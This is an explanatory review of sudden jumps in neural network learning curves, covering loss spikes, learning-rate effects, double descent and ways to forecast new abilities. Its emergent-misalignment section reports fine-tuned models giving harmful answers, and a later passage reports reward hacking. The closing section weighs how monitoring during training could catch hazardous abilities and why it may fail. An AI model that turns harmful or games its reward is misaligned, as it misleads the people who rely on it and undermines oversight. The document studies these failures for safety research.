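A learning curve can also change abruptly because of the training step size, a change in the schedule or errors in the data. Some of these abrupt changes make it look as if the network has gained an ability when it has learned nothing new.

### Steps that are too large for the curvature

On a curve with height ½λθ², where λ is the curvature, the slope is λθ, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The steps move θ away from the minimum when λ is greater than 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1. At λ = 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so θ jumps across the minimum at each step but gets closer to it. At λ = 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so each jump is larger than the last.

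When a network trains on all its data at every step, the largest curvature of its loss often rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. The loss curve becomes jagged, but the loss still falls over longer stretches because the growing oscillations tend to move the network to regions of lower curvature.

Crossing the boundary doesn't immediately raise the loss. If g is the gradient and κ the curvature along it, one step changes the loss by about

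change in loss ≈ −η|g|² × (1 − ηκ/2)

The loss therefore rises only when κ exceeds 2/η. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to fit a sum of two sine waves with η = 0.08, so the boundary was 25. At epoch 416 the largest curvature was above 25, but the loss was still falling. The loss rose sharply only when the curvature along the gradient also passed 25.

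### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss, usually followed by a recovery. The slingshots in grokking experiments are one kind, and Adam is especially prone to them. The measure of recent gradient size by which it divides each step is √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient:

new v = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

Gradients shrink as training succeeds, and v shrinks with them, so the steps can become too large even without rounding errors. Bai and colleagues found that on the curve ½θ², a spike began whenever η/√v reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. Their theory gives the same number for the momentum they used.

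If β₂ is close to 1, v depends mostly on its past values and responds slowly to new gradients. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, training became unstable at epoch 782 and the gradients began to grow, but v kept shrinking until epoch 845. Then v rose, the steps became smaller and the loss recovered. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, v responded at once and the loss only oscillated. Lowering β₂ also made spikes rarer in a language model with 187 million parameters, which is good evidence that the running average contributes to spikes at a more realistic scale. The proof covers only a single parameter, and Bai and colleagues expect the shape of the loss surface to matter too in large models.

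Bad data is another commonly suspected cause. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's developers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM. They went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. But in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that skipping such batches in smaller models only delayed the next spike, so the state of the network or the optimizer must also contribute.

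*K2-V2* (2025) reports a severe loss spike in the training of a 70-billion-parameter language model, near step 464,000, a little over a third of the way through. A monitoring program detected it and restarted training from an earlier checkpoint. The developers counted a step as a spike if its loss exceeded the recent median by more than five times the typical fluctuation, and most spikes fell in the first 40 per cent of the run. They rolled back training only for wide spikes. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones can lower test scores nearly to the level of guessing.

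The recovery from a wide loss spike can look like abrupt learning if the plot starts near the peak. Comparing the loss after the recovery with its trend before the spike usually shows which one occurred. If the loss returns to its old trend, the network has probably regained what it had lost. If it settles clearly below that trend, the spike may have moved the network to a different solution, a possibility that Bai and colleagues leave open.

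Sometimes the loss never recovers from a spike. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models at different learning rates. The losses were nearly identical for most of the run, but then the loss of the model with the higher rate rose and kept rising. The researchers trace such failures to the output layer, where Adam can make the scores of all tokens drift together. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. But the 16-bit format they used can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512, so scores of 300.2 and 300.8 both round to 300, although 0.2 and 0.8 would remain distinct.

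Two interventions support this account. Calculating the output layer with 32-bit numbers prevented the failure over the period tested, as did replacing Adam with gradient descent with momentum in that layer alone.

### Drops after a cut in the learning rate

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss surface to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Noise from small batches pushes the network from side to side as it moves down the valley. A high learning rate moves the network along the valley faster but keeps it higher up the sides. When the rate falls, the network settles towards the floor and the loss drops.

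The size of the drop is easy to calculate for one steep direction. If the gradient noise has variance σ², gradient descent hovers above the minimum with an average excess loss of

excess loss = ησ² / (4 − 2ηλ)

With λ = 1, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the excess from 0.026σ² to 0.0025σ². Half of that drop happens within about 35 steps, so the drop looks vertical on a plot of a long run.

Such cuts are routine in language model pretraining, where developers often hold the rate constant for most of the run and then lower it in a final "cooldown". *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) studies this stage in a 210-million-parameter model, trained for 26,400 steps before the rate goes to zero. Every experiment starts from the same pre-cooldown model, so differences between the later curves must come from the cooldown.

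The drop also depends on the optimizer. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) analyses a simple loss on which one optimizer does best at a constant learning rate η, while another cannot get below a floor proportional to η² and so benefits from lowering the rate.

A learning rate can also be too low. When K2-V2's fell below 0.0000015, the overall size of the model's parameters stopped changing, and the developers suspected the updates had become too small for the number format. A flat curve at that point would not show how difficult the task is.

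### Double descent over training time

In double descent over training time, the test loss falls, rises and then falls again, while the training loss keeps falling. This can happen when a network learns some real patterns quickly, then fits errors in its training data, and learns other real patterns only slowly. A simple formula reproduces the shape:

test loss = e^(−2t) + 0.3(1 − e^(−0.3t))² + 0.5e^(−0.04t)

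The first term is a pattern the network learns quickly, the second is the harm from fitting errors, and the third is a pattern it learns slowly. None of the three changes suddenly. Their total falls from 1.50 to 0.54 by time 2, rises to 0.61 by time 8, and falls to 0.37 by time 50.

Repeated text can have a similar effect in language models. *K2-V2* cites a 2022 finding by Hernandez and others that repetition can make the test loss rise midway through training. The developers removed duplicates from their data partly for this reason. Exact copies alone made up about 17 per cent of the documents they checked.

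The second descent can be mistaken for grokking, but in double descent the network has usually generalized somewhat before the test loss rises.

### Sudden changes of behaviour in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set, can change scores quickly without adding knowledge. When K2-V2's developers began a new training stage with different data, some scores rose at the very start and then stayed flat. The developers attribute this to a change in behaviour or output style.

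Emergent misalignment is a more troubling change. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and others then studied the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by freezing a model's weights and training a rank-1 adapter, a minimal addition that changes a weight matrix along a single direction. As Rao, Gong and colleagues recount in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Turner and others reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour and a matching change in the adapter.

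To look for the internal change, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's vector v at each step with its values five steps earlier and later:

turn at step t = cosine between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

A value of −1 means that v is moving in a straight line, and +1 means that it has reversed. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice showed a sudden jump in this measure near step 200. The jump did not coincide with the rise in harmful answers, which began soon after training started. When the model was retrained on good advice and then on bad advice again, the jump did not return.

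This evidence gives reason to doubt that the turn is the moment of misalignment, but it does not cleanly refute the idea, because Rao and colleagues compare the turn in the rank-1 adapter with behaviour from a run with a larger one. Their behavioural measure can also make a gradual decline look sharp, because it counts an answer as misaligned if another model rates it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The apparent speed of recovery was misleading too. The model seemed to realign after only 40 good examples and then to resist further misalignment, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, bad advice misaligned the model again.

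In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned with both random seeds. In one run of the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed level until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply, after the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. The team saved only eight checkpoints per run, so the fall could have taken an eighth of the run or more. They also looked for the last checkpoint without a statistically significant decline, but a small decline may already have begun by then.

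Other measurements show a more gradual change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the training loss as the loss fell. Varying the learning-rate schedule did not produce much better-aligned models that fitted the data equally well. Misalignment could still rise suddenly over training steps, however, if the loss fell suddenly.

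Studies show some agreement about the order of events. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that insecure code may appear slightly before broader misalignment. In 2025, Arnold and Lörch tracked several aspects of behaviour as order parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein say Arnold and Lörch found that alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total behavioural change and deteriorated last, after style and persona.

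### A table of causes

The first table gives the usual marks on the curves. Several entries in both tables are inferences from the mechanisms rather than experimental results.

| Cause | Training loss | Test loss | Individual examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle point, fresh data | Flat, then falls | Same as training loss | Those that need the same skill improve together |
| Ray interference | Reward flat, then rises | Reward on new cases follows training | Some get worse while others improve |
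| Grokking | Already low | High for a long time, then falls | Training examples are right long before test examples |
| All-or-nothing score | Falls smoothly | Falls smoothly | Probabilities rise steadily past a cutoff |
| Learning-rate cut | Drops at the cut | Usually drops at the cut | Many improve a little at once |
| Edge of stability | Jagged but falling | Often jagged too | Some swing from step to step |
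| Loss spike | Jumps, then usually recovers | Much the same | Many get worse, then recover |
| Double descent | Keeps falling | Falls, rises, falls again | The network fits wrong labels during the rise |

The second table covers measurements inside the network and further experiments.

| Cause | Internal measures | Other learning rates | Training a part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle point, fresh data | Useful weights or attention grow first | A lower rate lengthens the wait | The wait usually remains |
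| Ray interference | Gradients of the parts conflict | A lower rate lengthens the wait | A stalled part improves early |
| Grokking | A general circuit grows behind a memorized one | Timing changes | The delay can remain if data are still scarce |
| All-or-nothing score | No sudden change needed | The crossing moves | A continuous score removes the jump |
| Learning-rate cut | Weights fluctuate less | The drop moves with the cut | The drop still follows the cut |
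| Edge of stability | Largest curvature near 2/η | A lower rate raises the limit | Depends on that part's curvature |
| Loss spike | Adam's average lags behind the gradients | A lower rate makes spikes rarer | May help if one layer or task is responsible |
| Double descent | Errors fitted before slow patterns | Timing changes | The rise remains if that part has wrong labels |

Lowering the learning rate is a weak way to tell the first three causes apart. With small steps of plain gradient descent, halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to leave a saddle point, whether or not interference led the network there. A much lower rate also slowed training and raised the final loss in the chemistry models of *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), although it prevented spikes.

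The total can also change sharply without a sharp change in any one component. Barez and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which many attention heads gradually began to behave like induction heads, and only their combined effect was abrupt.

### One flat curve, worked through

Suppose that a network learns by on-policy reinforcement learning to solve two kinds of puzzle, reversing words and adding numbers, in equal proportions. Its overall success rate stays near 49 per cent from step 2,000 to step 10,000, then climbs to 95 per cent by step 10,300. A researcher could investigate as follows:

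1. She plots five runs separately on a linear axis. Each has a jump of about 300 steps, at a different time. This rules out an effect of averaging or of a logarithmic axis.
2. She calculates the average probability of a correct answer directly. It jumps too, which rules out a cutoff in the scoring.
3. She checks the logs. The learning rate and the mix of puzzles were constant, and performance had not collapsed before the plateau. She then restarts from step 9,000 with half the learning rate, and the jump moves from about step 10,000 to step 11,000. A scheduled change and recovery from a spike are now very unlikely, but every kind of slow learning remains possible.
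4. She tests the network on new puzzles. Its success rate matches training throughout, because the training puzzles were always new. This rules out grokking and double descent.
5. She separates the two kinds of puzzle, with 20,000 attempts at each per checkpoint. Success at reversal reached 98 per cent by step 2,000. Meanwhile, success at addition fell from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and it stayed below 1 per cent for most of the plateau. A slow start on addition can't explain why it got worse.
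6. She trains a new network on addition alone, with the same starting weights and the same number of addition attempts per step. It passes 50 per cent at about step 500. This rules out too little practice and a long wait that addition would cause by itself.
7. She measures the gradients before step 2,000, and the cosine between the two tasks is −0.3. Competition for shared parameters is now the best explanation for the fall in addition.
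8. She repeats the mixed training but supplies correct answers for addition. Addition now improves from the start, so its dependence on the network's own successes also matters.

Together, these results support ray interference, but they don't show why the network took 8,000 steps to recover once its success rate on addition had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Correct answers may have been too rare to learn from, or the weights needed for addition may have become so small that they grew slowly, as in a deep linear network. Both explanations predict a long flat stretch, an accelerating rise and a longer wait at a lower learning rate. Supplying correct answers does not distinguish them, because stronger gradients would also make small weights grow faster. To tell them apart, she would have to enlarge those weights at step 5,000 without changing the success rate, and in a real network she may not know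 which weights they are.

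## Whether a jump can be predicted

Checks like those on the puzzle-solving network explain a jump after it has happened. A developer who needs to predict one during training can ask three separate questions: whether the network will acquire an ability, when it will do so, and whether the change has already begun inside the network while its scores are flat.

Whether a jump will happen, whether it is under way, and when it will happen are separate questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. In modular addition, the size of the training set largely determines whether a network will eventually generalize, and the restricted loss shows the circular method forming during the plateau. Neither gives the step at which the test loss will drop.

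### Measures that depend on a known solution

Researchers could calculate attention progress and the restricted loss only because they already knew the task's solution. They could not calculate these measures for a task whose solution nobody has worked out.

Measures of this kind can still help with later networks. Once researchers knew how induction heads work, they could test for them in any new language model by giving it a repeated string of random tokens. But that test does not measure abilities that rely on a different mechanism. Even for induction heads, researchers cannot use a rising score to predict when the jump will happen unless earlier runs have shown how high the score must rise first.

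For parity tasks, Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any weight, which did not require knowing the relevant bits. This measure showed that the network was learning something, but not what it was learning or how much longer the plateau would last.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is a more general measure of this kind, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a way to quantify a network's complexity. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models whose parameters can vary in many ways without changing the function they compute.

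Take a minimum of the loss and consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks too, approximately as

volume ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Some cases need an extra logarithmic factor. With two parameters, x and y, and a minimum at zero, the coefficient depends on the shape of the loss:

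| Loss near the minimum | λ | Volume after ε shrinks a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1/100 |
| x² + y⁴ | 3/4 | about 1/32 |
| x² (y has no effect) | 1/2 | 1/10 |

If the loss rises quadratically from a minimum in d directions, the coefficient is d/2. Directions that leave the loss nearly unchanged add less than one half each, or nothing. A low coefficient therefore means that the parameters can vary a lot with little effect on the loss, and the solution is simple in this sense.

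Nobody can measure such a volume directly with millions of parameters. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint and let the parameters wander, using gradient steps with added noise and a penalty for straying too far. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of examples and β sets the strength of the noise. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the average rises only a little and the estimate is low.

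Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect jumps. It concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. With n examples, inference favours the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

if we ignore smaller terms. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. The simple solution is ahead until about 9,100 examples. At 8,000 examples, the odds in its favour are about 19,000 to 1, and at 10,200 they are about 16,000 to 1 against it. The preferred solution changes abruptly, although both solutions were available all along. But the quantity that increases here is the number of examples, and gradient descent does not carry out Bayesian inference.

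### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two networks, one of which was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The researchers divided its training into stages wherever the coefficient's curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

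| Steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned to predict from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use word positions and learned common phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so by this measure the network became simpler as it started to build its induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues can't explain this. Saddle-to-saddle theory describes networks that learn increasingly complex solutions and does not account for a fall.

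The second network, which had about 50,000 parameters, learned to work out a linear relationship from example pairs between steps 1,000 and 40,000 of training. From then until step 320,000, the coefficient fell and many weights in the last layers shrank to zero. Predictions for typical inputs kept improving, but those for unusually large inputs got worse. A developer who watched only the ordinary test loss would have missed this change. However, the change was slow, lasting 280,000 steps.

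Other random seeds gave similar stages, and simpler measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries in the second network. These results suggest that the coefficient detects real changes. They are weaker evidence that each boundary marks something important, because Hoogland and colleagues searched each stage with many measures, and some measure is likely to change in almost any long stretch of training. The word "drives" in their title also goes further than their evidence. They found that the changes coincide, but left it to future work to show that one causes the other.

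The coefficient can also be estimated for part of a network. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which George Wang and others calculated it for single attention heads. Heads of the same type had similar curves over training. Without having to specify a type of head in advance, the researchers also found a previously unknown group of heads that memorize common token sequences, even when other tokens come in between. But the calculation takes a lot of computation, and so far researchers have tried it only on toy models.

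### Detecting a change and warning of one

The stage boundaries in these experiments do not give advance warning of a jump, because locating them requires measurements from after the boundary as well as before it. Hoogland and colleagues found where a curve levels off by smoothing the whole curve and looking for points where its slope was smallest. They also found that the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500, when neither the outputs nor the attention patterns had visibly changed. But they knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

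According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way. Nobody has yet shown that the local learning coefficient can predict a transition before it happens.

A proper test would fix the measure and the alarm threshold before training starts, then count missed transitions and false alarms. False alarms could be a serious problem because few checkpoints come just before a jump. Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints, five of which come just before a jump. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would raise about 24 alarms, of which about 20 would be false.

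How much this matters depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In 2023, Biderman and others tried to forecast which training sequences a language model would memorize, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run. As Barez and colleagues explain, a false alarm wastes only a trial run that takes little compute, while a miss means training a full model that can leak the sequence. Biderman and others therefore argued that a forecaster should aim above all to avoid misses.

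Forecasts of bad behaviour during reinforcement learning have had some success too. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abahana and others of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while the quality of its answers falls. The study's forecast used measures such as the variety of the model's outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it rated the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The forecast is useful for one kind of failure and does not depend on a sudden jump in ability.

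### Copy heads and two kinds of transition

Whether any warning exists may depend on the type of transition. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Phase Transitions in Attention* for the previous-token head of the induction mechanism, which they call a copy head.

Their network has one attention layer and learns to output the preceding token at every position of a random sequence. For each number of training sequences, P, they calculated which attention map Bayesian inference favours. When P is small, it favours maps that need only small weights. As P grows, accurate prediction matters more.

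Two order parameters measure how strongly the network attends to all positions equally and how strongly it attends to the preceding token. With softmax attention, the network attends almost equally to all positions until P reaches about 300. The preferred map then jumps to copying and the loss drops abruptly, which is a first-order transition.

With linear attention, the network at first does not use the sequence. It then starts attending to all positions equally, in a second-order transition that the theory places at P ≈ 23, although the paper elsewhere gives a value of about 100. The shift from equal attention to copying is gradual and comes later, at a P of roughly 300 to 400.

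Two simple formulas show why one type of transition gives a warning and the other need not. Let m be the order parameter and S its cost, with the preferred m at the lowest point of S. For a second-order transition, a suitable cost is

S = r m²/2 + m⁴/4

where r falls as the amount of data grows. While r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. Once r is negative, it moves away continuously, to m = ±√(−r). Random fluctuations of m around zero have a variance proportional to 1/r, so they are ten times larger at r = 0.1 than at r = 1, and a hundred times larger at r = 0.01. An observer could in principle see them grow before m itself changes.

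For a first-order transition, an example is

S = r m²/2 − m⁴ + m⁶/2

At r = 1, the points m = 0, 1 and −1 are equally low. As r falls below 1, the lowest point jumps from 0 to ±1. But the surface at m = 0 still curves upwards, so fluctuations around zero remain moderate right up to the jump. Lavie and colleagues conclude that observation alone cannot predict the onset of copying in softmax attention. They know of only one paper, by Hennick and Corlouer, that has used growing fluctuations as a signal for linear attention.

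Lavie and colleagues' conclusion applies only to an observer without a theory. Their formula predicts the threshold, which grows roughly as L(ln L)² for sequences of length L. The formula matched experiments with different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. Near the transition, the copying solution exists as a second low point before it becomes the preferred one. An experimenter might be able to find this solution early by starting a network with a copying head and checking whether training preserves the head.

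The theory has limited implications for training time because each value of P on the horizontal axis represents a different network, trained on its own fixed data set until it settles. The theory predicts that a softmax network trained on 200 sequences will not learn to copy, however long it trains, while one trained on 400 eventually will. Networks trained with Adam agreed closely with these predictions, and every softmax run reached the preferred solution.

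A single run may still show signs of a jump beforehand. The network with 400 sequences has to move from equal attention to copying in small steps, and a researcher who knows the target could follow that movement, as Gopalani and Hu did with attention progress. When a network trains on fresh data, the amount of data grows with every step, but the network has no time to settle at each amount, so it may pass the threshold long before it starts to copy.

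### Forecasting by fine-tuning weaker models

Another approach is to train existing models directly on the ability in question. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models too weak to do a task from a few worked examples in the prompt can often learn it with fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models succeed. They use this pattern to forecast when a stronger model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

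They describe a model's strength by its pretraining loss, since models of different sizes with the same loss perform similarly. Accuracy on a task then follows a line with a bend:

accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is roughly the accuracy from guessing, A is the slope of the improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement starts. Fine-tuning with D examples shifts the bend to

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

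Snell and colleagues fitted k, α and C to many fine-tuning runs. They then predicted the threshold for a model without fine-tuning by setting D to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt.

To test the method, they fitted it only to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the OpenLLaMA family, then compared the predictions with results from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. They also removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed:

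| Task | Further compute needed to reach the ability |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a model of fixed size, it is proportional to the number of training steps, so with a lead of 4.3 a forecast could be made from a checkpoint 23 per cent of the way to the threshold, but with a lead of 1.9 only from one 53 per cent of the way.

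These are the best figures for each task. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones failed. Three of the small model's checkpoints were already just past the threshold, though their accuracy was below 3 per cent. Snell and colleagues used the same four tasks to compare versions of their formula, so the errors may be somewhat larger on a new task.

An error of 0.1 can also be substantial. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored almost zero. The predicted threshold was only about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (likely range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this prediction because they had no larger model trained on the same data. Within a single run, the loss falls slowly late in training, so a small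 error in the threshold loss becomes a large error in the predicted number of steps.

The method predicts whether and when a jump will happen without any knowledge of the mechanism. It needs a set of questions with correct answers, so someone must already have thought of the ability. It may also work less well for abilities that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. It might speed up a change that was coming anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has, like the hidden abilities that Park and colleagues found in image models.

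### The safety argument for internal measures

The difficulty of prediction matters most for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping to make weapons. The argument for monitoring a network's internals during training has four premises:

1. Developers test what a model can do at intervals, because thorough tests take time and money.
2. A hazardous ability could appear within a small share of a training run, and therefore between two tests.
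3. Test scores may stay flat until the ability appears, so the earlier tests would give no warning.
4. Something inside the network changes before the scores do, and developers can measure it while training continues.

If all four are true, developers should monitor internal progress as well as behaviour. Barez and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), a research agenda based on singular learning theory, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues hope that detecting transitions will show evaluators when and where to look. Ideally, developers could then stop a run or prevent a dangerous ability from forming.

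The fourth premise has the least support. In BERT and in the biography experiments, attention patterns formed before the abilities they supported, so there can be time for a warning. But no one has yet used any measure to predict an ability that wasn't already known.

More frequent testing could also weaken the second premise. If a jump takes 1 per cent of a run and tests come every 10 per cent, developers may discover the ability nearly a tenth of the run too late. If they ran a test that takes little compute every half per cent, at least one would fall within the jump. Frequent testing requires no theory of the network's internals, but it cannot detect a jump before it starts, and it misses abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

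Critics can also point out that the average loss is predictable, and that once models have begun to improve at a task, their performance can be forecast much further ahead. Snell and colleagues mention a forecast by OpenAI across a thousandfold increase in compute. Where an all-or-nothing score creates the apparent jump, a continuous score would give enough warning. But this argument does not cover every ability, because Snell and colleagues still saw a sharp threshold on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored the models by the probability of the correct answer. Under the quanta model, a smooth average loss can also consist of many separate jumps.

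*Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists several ways in which its programme could fail. Transitions may account for only a few important structures, or they may be so frequent that nobody can tell which ones matter. A single transition may involve most of the network, so researchers would again have to interpret the whole network. Researchers may also understand many transitions separately but be unable to combine them into an account of the final model. In a later review of the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy added that the theory lacks a link between ideal Bayesian inference and the gradient descent that developers use.

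Monitoring can also fail because a network may change how it performs a task. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which different components took over an algorithm without the model losing the ability, and in which some induction heads later became other kinds of heads. A measure based on the original components could fall even though the model was as capable as before.

Most of the evidence also comes from small systems. The networks used to test the local learning coefficient and the copy-head theory are tiny by current standards. Snell and colleagues tested larger models, but checked their forecasts only up to 13 billion parameters.

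Preventing a hazardous ability may be easier than predicting it when developers can name the ability in advance. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by O'Brien and others (2026), who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological hazards. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Like forecasting by fine-tuning, this method does not protect against an ability nobody has thought of.
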